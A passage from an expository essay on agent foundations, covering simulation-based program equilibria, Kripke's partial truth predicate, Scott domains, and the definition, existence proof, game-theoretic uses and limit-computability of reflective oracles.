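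Cooper and colleagues solved this by making all the simulations stop at the same depth. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. T is the number of entries before the first one below ε. If T = 0, the program makes its opening move. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on copies of the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Removing these numbers lowers T, so the simulations are nested at most T levels deep. Their results form a complete history of T rounds of a repeated game, and the program responds to that history with the strategy its designer chose.

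The number of calls still grows exponentially with T, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of the calls are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses each result, and the strategy itself runs in polynomial time, the expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, with shared random numbers, these programs have an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the players could achieve together and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can guarantee itself when the other players choose their strategies to hurt it. Tennenholtz had proved a similar result, known as a folk theorem, for programs that compare source code.

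### When each program has its own random numbers

Without shared random numbers, a program has to simulate the others using its own. It then learns how they might have acted, but not how they will act in this match. Cooper and colleagues show what goes wrong in a game where three pirates divide 30 gold pieces:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
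- If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
- A single lawyer doesn't affect the others' shares, but costs the pirate who hired the lawyer 1 piece if nobody defects.

Pirate 1 gets 14 pieces for defecting, or 9 if both of the others hire lawyers. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each set of simulations. Each of the other pirates then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of whether pirate 1 is really defecting. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66, so pirate 1 gains by deviating in both cases.

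They also proved that programs that use each other's code only by running it can't sustain full cooperation in this game, as long as they don't punish each other by refusing to halt. A program's depth is the number of levels in its nest of simulations, which depends on its random numbers. A program can detect only deviations that occur at a lower depth than its own. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever its depth is at least t. To deter this, pirate 2 must have depth at least t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But then pirate 2 could defect whenever its depth is at least t + 1, and to deter that, pirate 1 must have depth at least t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of t.

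The folk theorem still holds without shared random numbers if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. In such games, punishments add up, so it doesn't matter whether the punishers act at the same time.

Sometimes only one player needs to simulate. In another of the paper's examples, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can keep all of it or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if both runs return the $4. If player 1's program ran only one check, player 2 could average $2.25 by keeping all $6 with probability 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning the $4. With two checks, keeping all $6 with any positive probability earns player 2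 less than $2 on average. Nobody has yet worked out exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain without shared random numbers.

### What a program cannot do with partial information

Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem requires a function that preserves order. If such a function gives an output while its input is still ⊥, it must keep that output whatever the input turns out to be. The ε-grounded program meets this condition because any move it makes outright does not depend on its opponent.

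"Cooperate if no proof is found, and defect otherwise" violates the condition. While an unlimited search is running, its result is ⊥. The rule maps ⊥ to C and a successful search to D, but D is not above C in the order. FairBot's rule of defecting when there is no proof fails for the same reason, which is why FairBot needs an oracle. DupocBot(k) avoids the problem by limiting its search, so a failed search returns an ordinary result. But its action depends on its opponent's source code, so a theory of behaviour alone still doesn't cover it.

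Exact maximisation violates the other condition, continuity. Suppose an agent computes the difference in value between two actions to ever greater accuracy, and must take action 1 if the difference is zero or more and action 0 if it is negative. If the difference is exactly zero, no estimate can rule out a slightly negative difference, so the agent never acts. Such ties are unavoidable at equilibrium in games whose only equilibria are mixed, because players are indifferent between the actions they randomise over. Reflective oracles avoid both problems by assigning values even to machines that never halt and by randomising at ties.

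### Kripke's partial truth predicate

Order-theoretic fixed points have been more influential in the theory of truth. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), the philosopher Saul Kripke showed that a language can contain its own truth predicate, despite Tarski's theorem, if some sentences are neither true nor false.

The construction starts with a truth predicate that applies to nothing and works in stages. At the first stage, sentences that don't mention truth, such as "2 + 2 = 4", get their ordinary values. At the next stage, "'2 + 2 = 4' is true" becomes true, and so on. A compound sentence gets a value once its parts determine one. For example, "A or B" is true once A is true, even if B has no value. Later stages add values but never change earlier ones, so the operation that takes each stage to the next preserves order and has a least fixed point. The finite stages may not be enough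 to reach it. For example, the series "2 + 2 = 4", "'2 + 2 = 4' is true", and so on never ends, so the sentence "every sentence in that series is true" gets its value only after all the finite stages.

The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", has no value at any stage or in any fixed point of the operation. "This sentence is true" has no value in the least fixed point, but it is true in some larger fixed points and false in others. The liar sentence has the same form as the earlier "do the opposite" equation, and "this sentence is true" has the same form as the "copy" equation.

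The construction limits what the language can express. Since the liar has no truth value, we would like to say that it isn't true, but that statement has no truth value in Kripke's language either, so we have to use another language to make it.

### Scott's domains

Simulation-based programs take other programs, and possibly themselves, as inputs. A theory of their behaviour therefore needs a space D whose elements are also functions on D. By Cantor's argument, no set with more than one element can correspond one-to-one with the set of all functions from it to itself. In 1969 the logician Dana Scott showed that an ordered set D can correspond one-to-one with the set of its *continuous* functions to itself, where "continuous" has the same meaning as in Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem.

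Scott built D in stages. The first stage, D₀, has two elements, ⊥ and a single value above it. Each later stage consists of the order-preserving functions from the previous stage to itself. D₁ contains three of the four functions from D₀ to itself, excluding the one that swaps the two elements, which is the function Cantor's argument used. D₂ contains 10 of the 27 functions from D₁ to itself. Each element of one stage has a counterpart in the next, and each element of the next has a best approximation in the one before. An element of D is an infinite sequence with one entry from each stage, in which every entry is the best approximation of the one after it.

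Every continuous function from D to itself is represented by an element of D, so D satisfies the hypothesis of Lawvere's theorem for those functions. The diagonal argument therefore produces a fixed point for each of them. Iteration from ⊥ also produces one.

The same method gives a space for deterministic players that can only run each other. Each element of this space is a continuous function from the space to {⊥, C, D}. CopyBot is the least c that satisfies c(d) = d(c) for every player d. When d always cooperates, c(d) = C. When d is CopyBot itself, the equation becomes c(c) = c(c), and iterating from ⊥ gives ⊥. The space excludes CliqueBot, because CliqueBot distinguishes between programs that behave identically. Cooper and colleagues exclude such programs with a recursive definition, which lets a program run its opponent only against the submitted programs or others that meet the definition.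 This prevents a program from comparing source code indirectly by checking how its opponent treats CliqueBot.

Very little of agent foundations uses domain theory, the study of spaces like Scott's. Garrabrant's 2018 list of MIRI results attributes none of them to the order-theoretic theorems, and Cooper and colleagues use arguments about probability and depth to prove that their programs halt. Domain theory describes what programs compute when they run each other, and allows ⊥ as an answer. But agent foundations mostly studies idealised agents that must choose an action even when a computation never finishes or two options are exactly tied.

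## Building an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult it

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads (1) or tails (0). The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code, which the recursion theorem makes possible. Let x be the first program's choice and y the second's. If both predicted each other correctly and played to win, then x = y and y = 1 − x. Together these give x = 1 − x, which neither 0 nor 1 solves, so at least one program must predict wrongly or never finish.

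In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who argued in 1987 that perfect rationality is unattainable because a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly only when it is not also playing against them.

Giving both players a halting oracle doesn't let them predict each other. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. A player with one can predict any ordinary opponent by asking about a program that runs the opponent and halts only if the opponent plays heads. But two players that both use the oracle are no longer ordinary programs, so it can't answer questions about them. A second oracle could answer questions about programs that use the first, a third about programs that use the second, and so on. Even then, a player could predict only opponents with weaker oracles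 than its own, so two players with equally strong oracles still couldn't predict each other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) contrasts this hierarchy with a single oracle that answers questions about machines that use it.

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In the only Nash equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. But to use the theory, one has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and her coauthors argue that real players are physical objects, no more special than rocks or clouds. They wanted an agent to predict other agents the same way it predicts everything else in its environment, and they achieved this with an oracle that answers some questions at random.

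### The definition

An oracle machine, or "machine" for short, is a program that can flip coins with any rational bias and can call an oracle O. Each call passes O a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. The question is roughly whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and O replies 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may itself call O. Each reply is an independent random event, even when a machine repeats a call, so the probabilities of replying 1 to each pair completely describe an oracle.

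Suppose first that M is certain to halt and return 0 or 1. An oracle O is *reflective* if it satisfies two conditions for every such M and every p:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O(M, p) is always 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O(M, p) is always 0.

If the probability is exactly p, O may reply 1 with any probability. Since M can consult O, the replies determine how machines behave, and that behaviour restricts the replies. The conditions therefore amount to a fixed-point equation for O.

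The liar machine L calls O(L, 1/2) and returns the opposite of the reply. Let x be the probability that the reply is 1, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the first condition would make x = 1, and then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the second condition would make x = 0, and then 1 − x would be 1. So x must be 1/2. The oracle and L then each return 0 and 1 equally often, and both conditions hold.

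The oracle's reply can also be a biased coin flip. If the liar calls O with threshold 0.9 instead, the liar must return 1 with probability 0.9, so the oracle replies 1 with probability 0.1. A machine that calls O on itself with threshold 1/2 and copies the reply has three solutions, x = 0, 1/2 and 1, and different reflective oracles can use different ones.

For machines that may run forever, Fallenstein and colleagues change the second condition. O(M, p) must be 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The reply must be 1 for p below 0.3 and 0 for p above 0.5. A tidier version, which Kusum (2026) uses in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, requires a single number q for each machine, between the probability that it returns 1 and one minus the probability that it returns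 0. The oracle replies 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and may randomise only when p = q. In the example, q can be any number from 0.3 to 0.5. In effect, the oracle treats M as a machine that always halts, by dividing the 0.2 probability of never halting between the two outputs.

Some such leeway is unavoidable. Let the persistent liar be the machine P that keeps calling O(P, 1/2) until the reply is 0, then returns 1. If the oracle replied 0 with positive probability, P would eventually return 1 with certainty, so the oracle should never have replied 0. It must therefore always reply 1, and P runs forever. P then has probability 0 of returning 1. If the definition required q to equal that probability, the reply would have to be 0, and no oracle could satisfy the definition. The actual definition allows any q from 0 to 1 for a machine that never halts, so q = 1 is acceptable.

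### Why a reflective oracle exists

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues have to find replies to infinitely many queries at once. They use two functions, query and eval, whose values lie between 0 and 1. query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle replies 1 to (M, p), and eval(M) is the proposed value of q for M. They then construct a set-valued map f that takes a pair (query, eval) and returns the set of all updated pairs (query′, eval′) that follow certain rules. A fixed point of f gives a reflective oracle.

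The rules for query′ restate the definition:

- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number in [0, 1].

Each rule for eval′ covers only one step of computation. We count the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so each step turns it into another machine.

- If M's first step is an ordinary computation that leads to N, then eval′(M) = eval(N).
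- If M flips a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, then eval′(M) = r·eval(N) + (1 − r)·eval(N′).
- If M calls the oracle on (M′, p) and becomes N after the reply 1 and N′ after the reply 0, the rule is the same with r = query(M′, p).
- If M halts, eval′(M) is its output. If the output is neither 0 nor 1, eval′(M) can be any number in [0, 1].

We use the one-step rule to define eval′(M) because the probability that M returns 1 when it runs with the proposed oracle can jump. If x is the chance of the reply 1, the persistent liar P returns 1 with probability 1 when x < 1, but with probability 0 when x = 1. The one-step rule gives eval′(P) = (1 − x) + x·eval(P), which is continuous. At a fixed point, eval(P) must be 1 if x < 1 and can take any value if x = 1.

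The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, due to Fan and Glicksberg, now applies to f if its hypotheses hold. We check them in turn.

The space consists of pairs (query, eval). Each pair is an infinite list of numbers in [0, 1], and we saw earlier that the set of all such lists is compact and convex.

Each entry of (query′, eval′) either has one permitted value or can take any value in [0, 1], and the choice for one entry doesn't restrict the others. So the set f returns is a product of single points and copies of [0, 1], which is nonempty, closed and convex.

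To show that the graph of f is closed, suppose a sequence of pairs (queryₙ, evalₙ) converges to (query, eval), and updated pairs permitted by f converge to (query′, eval′). The rules for eval′ use only sums and products, so they still hold in the limit. For query′, suppose eval(M) > p. Then evalₙ(M) > p from some n onward, so the updated query values equal 1 from there on, and so does their limit. The case eval(M) < p is symmetric. If eval(M) = p, any limit is allowed.

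So f has a fixed point. We take query as the oracle's reply probabilities, and we still have to show that eval(M) lies between the probability that M returns 1 and one minus the probability that it returns 0. We prove by induction on T that, for every machine M, eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps and at most one minus the probability that it returns 0 within T steps. At T = 0 the bounds are 0 and 1, and they hold because eval(M) lies in [0, 1]. If the bounds hold for T, averaging them over M's possible successors using the one-step rules gives the bounds for T + 1. Letting T go to infinity completes the proof.

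The values of f are convex because the oracle can randomise at exact ties. If it had to give a definite reply at a tie, Kakutani's theorem would not apply and the liar machine would have no solution, as with the agent that does the opposite of its forecast. The proof needs a theorem for set-valued functions because the oracle must be exactly right except at ties. If the oracle could be slightly wrong near ties, its chance of replying 1 could rise continuously from 0 to 1 around p, and a fixed-point theorem for continuous functions would be enough.

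The same proof works if we require the oracle to be reflective only on some set R of queries and fix its replies to all others in advance. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the proof to machines with more than two possible outputs. In that version, eval(M) is a probability distribution over the outputs, so that the separate thresholds add up to 1.

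### How the recursion theorem and Kakutani's theorem work together

Writing the liar machine requires the recursion theorem because the machine contains its own source code. If we used that theorem to write a program that runs itself and returns the opposite, the program would never halt. The liar machine halts because it calls the oracle instead of running itself, and the oracle always replies. Kakutani's theorem is not used to write the liar's code, but it provides the oracle's replies about every machine at once, including machines that contain their own code.

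SamEisenstat (2017), in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*, found a closer connection with the diagonal theorems. Lawvere's theorem requires a table that lists every function of some kind, and ordinary programs that always halt can't provide one. With a reflective oracle, such a table exists for random functions. The entry in row i and column n is a probability, and every function from numbers to probabilities that some always-halting machine can implement appears as a row.

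Building the table requires replacing each machine M that might not halt with one that always does, without changing M's output probabilities if it already halts. Eisenstat's replacement never runs M. It calls O(M, 1/2) and flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's reply. On tails, it takes the half of [0, 1] that contains q according to the reply, calls the oracle on the midpoint of that half, and flips again, continuing until it gets heads. The replies are the binary digits of q. If q = 0.3, for example, they begin 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The machine returns the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, which makes the probability of returning 1 exactly 0.3. It needs two calls on average. If q equals a midpoint, either reply gives the correct probability. For example, 1/2 can be written in binary as 0.1000… or 0.0111…, and both give the same total.

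Cantor's trick of reversing the diagonal now produces another row of the table instead of a contradiction. That row's diagonal entry must equal one minus itself, so it is 1/2. Eisenstat applies the same argument to any continuous function from [0, 1]ᵐ to itself, using an oracle that also has information about that function, to recover Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's. As he says, this is circular, because the proof that the oracle exists uses Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem. But it shows that the table contains enough rows for Lawvere's argument to work.

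### An agent that makes one oracle call

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues consider causal decision theory, which evaluates each action by the consequences it would cause. Let W(a) be a machine that simulates the agent's world with the agent's output replaced by a. W can represent uncertainty about the world by picking a hypothesis at random and simulating it. Suppose W(0) and W(1) both halt with probability 1, and let u be a utility function with rational values in [0, 1].

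The agent can't simply run W many times and average the results, because the world may contain other agents doing the same to it. Instead, let E be the machine that runs W(0) and W(1) once each and then flips a coin that comes up 1 with probability

(u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1)/2.

Averaged over all the random events in the two runs, this probability is greater than 1/2 if action 1 has the higher expected utility, and less than 1/2 if action 0 does. The agent's whole program A is then

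A = O(E, 1/2).

If O is reflective on this query, A takes the better action. Conversely, if A takes the better action whenever there is one, O satisfies both conditions on this query, since that is all they require. In one of the paper's examples, the agent gets $20 for action 0 and $15 for action 1. If these payoffs have utilities 1 and 3/4, E returns 1 with probability 3/8, so the oracle replies 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

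The agent passes E's source code to the oracle instead of running E, so it always halts and other machines can safely simulate it. It also avoids the five-and-ten agent's trouble with spurious proofs, because it evaluates an action by substituting that action into W instead of proving what would follow from taking it. But the agent's designer has to supply W, and so must already know how to say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

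### Why such agents play a Nash equilibrium

In this construction, W can contain other agents of the same kind. Suppose there are n agents, and a machine F gives the outcome for every combination of their actions. Let W_i(a) be the outcome when agent i takes action a and the others run their own programs. We construct E_i from W_i as before, and let A_i = O(E_i, 1/2). The recursion theorem again allows each E_i to refer to the other agents' programs, which in turn refer to E_i.

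Let s_i be the probability that A_i returns 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the mixed strategies s₁, …, sₙ are a Nash equilibrium if and only if O is reflective on the n queries (E₁, 1/2), …, (Eₙ, 1/2).

The proof compares the conditions for a Nash equilibrium with the conditions for O to be reflective. In a Nash equilibrium, s_i must be 1 if action 1 gives player i a strictly higher expected payoff against the other players' strategies, and 0 if it gives a strictly lower one. If the payoffs are equal, s_i can be anything. For O to be reflective on (E_i, 1/2), it must always reply 1 if E_i returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and always reply 0 if that probability is below 1/2. At exactly 1/2, it can reply 1 with any probability. E_i is chosen so that it returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. Since s_i is the probability that the oracle replies 1,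 the two sets of conditions are the same.

In Matching Pennies, let each player's utility be 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Then E₁ returns 1 with probability s₂, and E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, the oracle would set s₁ = 1 and therefore s₂ = 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, it would set s₁ = 0 and therefore s₂ = 1. So s₂ = 1/2, and since the second player is then mixing, s₁ = 1/2 too. The players' programs contain no coin flips of their own, so all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle.

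The proof needs the oracle's replies to be independent. If repeated calls on the same pair gave the same reply throughout a match, the second player could make the first player's call, learn its move and win every time. With independent replies, repeating the call gives only a new random reply with the same probabilities.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents defect, even against exact copies of themselves. If we divide the earlier payoffs by 3, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1/3, whatever the other player does. If action 1 is cooperation, E_i returns 1 with probability 1/3, and the oracle replies 0. An agent that chooses through W_i treats the opponent's choice as fixed while it compares its own two actions, but FairBot cooperates with its copy because its decision depends on a proof about the opponent's decision.

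Fallenstein and colleagues relate their condition to *self-ratification*, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss in connection with causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best one after the agent accounts for the evidence of having chosen it. Against an accurate predictor in Matching Pennies, choosing heads is evidence that the opponent has chosen the winning reply, so heads fails this test, but flipping a coin passes it.

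Every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs also comes from some reflective oracle. We fix the replies to the n queries (E_i, 1/2) at the equilibrium probabilities and use the existence proof to choose all the other replies. When F only reports the players' actions, the machines E_i make no other calls, so the other replies don't affect these machines. Equilibria correspond one-to-one with the replies to these n queries, but many oracles share those replies and differ on other queries. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, describes the correspondence as one-to-one between equilibria and the reflective oracles themselves, which is too strong.

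### From games to oracles

Conversely, one can obtain an oracle from the equilibrium of a game. Let R be a finite set of n queries, (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ). Suppose that the machines in R call the oracle only on queries in R, and that each makes at most B calls. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, whose equilibria give the replies of an oracle that is reflective on R.

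Each query (M_i, p_i) has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 will be the oracle's probability of replying 1. This player gets a payoff of p_i for playing 0. For playing 1, its payoff should be the probability that M_i returns 1, so that it compares the same two numbers as the oracle.

We can't compute the second payoff from the main players' own actions, because a player's choice would then change the probability it is supposed to measure. For example, the liar machine returns 0 after the reply 1. If the main player's own action counted as the reply, it would get 0 for playing 1 and 1/2 for playing 0, so it would always play 0. But an oracle that always replies 0 makes the liar always return 1, so the reply is wrong. A machine that makes the same call twice also needs two independent replies, and a single player supplies only one action.

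The construction therefore gives each main player B copy players, which provide independent replies. Each copy has an auxiliary player, which keeps the copy's probabilities equal to the main player's. The copy gets 1 if it matches its auxiliary, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary gets 1 if it matches the main player but the copy does not, and 0 otherwise. Each query has one main player, B copies and B auxiliaries, so n queries require n(2B + 1) players.

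At every equilibrium, the copy plays 1 with the same probability as the main player. Let s be the main player's probability of playing 1 and c the copy's. The auxiliary expects s(1 − c) from playing 1 and (1 − s)c from playing 0, a difference of s − c. If c were less than s, the auxiliary would always play 1, and the copy would do the same to match it. Then c would be 1, which cannot be less than s. If c were greater than s, the auxiliary and the copy would always play 0, so c would be 0, which cannot be greater than s.

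For the liar machine, n = 1 and B = 1, so the game has three players:

- The main player gets 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it gets 1 if the copy plays 0 and 0 if the copy plays 1.
- The copy gets 1 if it matches the auxiliary.
- The auxiliary gets 1 if it matches the main player and the copy does not.

Let s be the probability that the main player plays 1. The copy plays 1 with the same probability, so the main player expects 1 − s from playing 1. If s were below 1/2, the main player would always play 1, and if s were above 1/2, it would always play 0. Both cases contradict the assumed value of s, so s = 1/2. The copy is then mixing, which it will do only if the auxiliary also plays 1 with probability 1/2. This is the game's only equilibrium, and it gives the oracle's reply found earlier.

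A slightly more complex liar program calls O on itself twice with threshold 1/2, and returns 0 only if both replies are 1. It has n = 1 and B = 2, so its game has five players. If O replies 1 with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x². This must equal 1/2, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.707. No finite number of fair coin flips produces this probability exactly. An algorithm for finding equilibria must therefore either give approximate answers or represent such numbers symbolically, as solutions of polynomial equations.

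For finite sets of queries that meet the two conditions, finding a reflective oracle is thus equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium, so any algorithm for one solves the other. The oracle's existence follows from Nash's theorem without an infinite-dimensional argument. However, translating a game into queries and back can add players. The two-player game Matching Pennies becomes two queries whose machines make two calls each, and translating these back gives a game with ten players.

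The restriction to a fixed number of calls excludes even some machines that halt with probability 1, such as one that flips a coin before each call and stops at the first tails. Covering these machines, or all machines at once, requires the general existence proof.

### What the oracle does not tell its users

A machine can use the oracle to find q for any other machine to any desired precision. Wyeth and colleagues do this by binary search. Each reply halves the interval in which q can lie, so ten calls locate it to within about 0.001. If the search tests q exactly, the oracle replies at random and the search may continue on either side, but later replies still bring it closer to q.

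The oracle doesn't generally reveal q exactly. If it replies 1 to (M, p), then q may be greater than p or equal to it. Repeating the call sometimes shows which, since the oracle can give both replies only if q equals p. But even when they are equal, it may reply 1 almost every time, or even every time.

Suppose a liar tries to detect a tie, where its probability of returning 1 equals the threshold, by calling the oracle about itself ten times with threshold 1/2. It returns 0 only if every reply is 1. It must return 1 with probability 1/2, so the chance of ten 1s is also 1/2, and each reply is 1 with probability of about 0.933. The liar therefore gets both 0s and 1s only about half the time. With more calls, each reply is even more likely to be 1. The persistent liar, which sets no limit on the number of calls, gets the reply 1 forever.

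If a machine could always find out whether its own q was at least 1/2, it could return 0 if so and 1 if not, and no oracle could be right about it. An agent can therefore know its own probabilities only approximately, though it can use Eisenstat's procedure to act with exactly those probabilities.

A reflective oracle also doesn't reveal whether a machine halts. As jessicata recounts, an earlier version of the definition required the oracle to reply 0 about any machine that might fail to halt with some oracle, which gave away information about halting. In the current version, the replies about a machine that never halts can be consistent with any q. Wyeth and colleagues observe that one can use this freedom to encode any information in an oracle, so every infinite sequence of bits is computable with some reflective oracle.

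Two players must also use the same oracle. Suppose each gets 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. One reflective oracle can have both players choose action 0, and another can have both choose action 1. If one player consults the first oracle and the other consults the second, they will choose different actions every time, although each oracle answers correctly about the machines that use it. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The definition also doesn't determine which equilibrium a shared oracle selects when there are several. The existence proof relies on compactness, so it provides no way to compute the oracle's answers, although some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

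## Computing a reflective oracle and learning with one

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists, but no program can compute one to a guaranteed accuracy. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this follows from a variant of the liar machine. Suppose a program could compute the oracle's reply probabilities to within 1/3. Let T be a machine that uses this program to estimate the probability that the oracle replies 1 to the query (T, 1/2), then returns 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. T flips no coins and calls no oracle, so its output is certain, and the oracle's reply to this query must be certain too. The probability being estimated is therefore 0 or 1, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which. So T returns the opposite of the correct reply, which is a contradiction.

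### The cost of Brouwer's theorem

The difficulty also arises outside reflective oracles. Every computable continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a computable fixed point, but this fails in two dimensions. In 1963 Vladimir Orevkov constructed a map on the computable points of the unit square that moves every one of them. Günter Baigger (1985) constructed a computable map that is continuous on the whole square and also moves every computable point. Baigger's map has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, but no program can compute its coordinates.

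The construction starts with a list of intervals that cover every computable number between 0 and 1 but have total length at most 1/4. To make the list, we run programs 1, 2, 3, … in parallel. When program n has printed n + 3 binary digits of a number, we add an interval of length 2^−(n+2) that contains every number starting with those digits. The map moves every point whose coordinates both lie in the intervals, so each of its fixed points has at least one coordinate outside them, and no program can compute that coordinate.

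For any computable continuous function f, a search will eventually find a point that f moves by less than a given amount, but it can take exponential time. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a class of problems, PPAD, that captures this kind of difficulty. In a PPAD problem, a short program describes a network of one-way streets. Each junction has at most one street in and one street out, and we know one junction with a street out but none in. The route that starts there must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or any other endpoint in the network. The network can have 2ⁿ junctions even though the program is short, so following the route may take far too long.

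The search for an approximate fixed point of f gives such a network. We cut a triangle into small triangles and give each corner one of three colours according to the direction in which f moves it. A route enters a small triangle through an edge whose ends have colours 1 and 2. It leaves through another such edge if there is one. Otherwise the third corner has colour 3, and the route stops. In that triangle f moves the three corners in conflicting directions, and because they are close together and f is continuous, it hardly moves them at all.

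Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the same for approximate Nash equilibria, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. Computing a reflective oracle is similarly hard, because the oracle's replies to suitable queries are the equilibrium strategies of a game. These theorems concern the hardest cases, so better algorithms for special kinds of game don't affect them. A polynomial-time algorithm for all of PPAD would remove the difficulty, but it would also refute a standard assumption of lattice-based cryptography.

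### Finding an oracle by trial and error

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is nevertheless limit-computable. A program can print a sequence of approximations to each reply probability that converges to the right value, though it never knows how close it is. The program searches through unfinished oracles, level by level:

1. It lists all queries as q₁, q₂, …. At level k it guesses the probability of the reply 1 for each of the first k queries. Every guess is a multiple of 2^−k, so there are finitely many combinations.
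2. It runs the machines in these queries for at most k steps, using the guesses. If the guess for a call is v, the machine gets the reply 1 with probability v − 2^−(k+1) and the reply 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^−(k+1). Otherwise the run stops without output, as it does if the machine makes a call that is not yet on the list.
3. It rejects the guesses if they contradict the results. If a machine returns 1 with probability above p, the guess for that machine and p must be 1. If it returns 0 with probability above 1 − p, the guess must be 0.
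4. If the guesses pass, it goes on to level k + 1, where it adds a guess for the next query and may change each old guess by at most 2^−(k+1). If no combination passes, it goes back a level and tries another.

Step 2 subtracts small amounts to allow for rounding, so the computed probabilities never exceed the true ones for any oracle that rounds to the current guesses. The test therefore never rejects a correct oracle too early.

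Suppose the first query on the list is the liar machine's query about itself with threshold 1/2, and the liar takes ten steps to finish. At levels 1 to 9 the liar produces no output, so every guess v for this query passes. At level 10 it returns 1 with probability 1 − v − 2^−11 and 0 with probability v − 2^−11. If either number is above 1/2, the test requires a guess on the opposite side of 1/2 from v. Only v = 1/2 passes. If the search began with the guess 0, it could have raised that guess by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … + 2^−10, which is just short of 1/2. It must then return to level 1 and start from another guess.

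The search never runs out of guesses, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its probabilities gives guesses that pass at every level. Each level has finitely many combinations, so the search returns to it only finitely often, and the guesses at that level eventually stop changing. The computed output probabilities rise towards the true ones as the level increases. If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the computed probability also exceeds p from some level onward, and from then on the guess for (M, p) is 1. The same argument works for the output 0, so the limit is a reflective oracle.

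Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. Trial and error replaces Kakutani's theorem as a way of finding the oracle, but the proof still relies on the earlier existence theorem, which depends on Kakutani's, to show that the search never halts. If there were no reflective oracle, the search would run out of options and halt. The method is also impractical, because at level 10 there are 1025¹⁰ combinations of guesses, or about 10³⁰, for only ten queries.

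Their oracle satisfies the looser definition, which lets it randomise at any threshold where a machine's chance of not halting leaves the answer undetermined. Wyeth and colleagues adapted the search to the stricter definition, which uses a single number q for each machine, and to machines with more than two outputs. They added tests to check that the replies about a machine switch from 1 to 0 only once as the threshold rises, and that the switching points for its different outputs can add up to 1.

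Limit-computability also implies that no program can decide halting with every reflective oracle. A halting oracle can determine whether a sequence of approximations will ever again change by more than a given amount, so it can compute any limit-computable function to any accuracy. If a program could decide halting using the limit-computable oracle O, a machine with access to O could compute O's answer about the machine itself and return the opposite.

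Some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. An oracle's answers about machines that never halt can encode any sequence of bits, including one that no program can approximate in the limit. A program that approximated an oracle encoding that sequence would also approximate the sequence. Wyeth and colleagues ask what all reflective oracles have in common. Every computable probability distribution over sequences is computable with every reflective oracle, but it is not known whether any other distributions are.

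### The grain of truth problem

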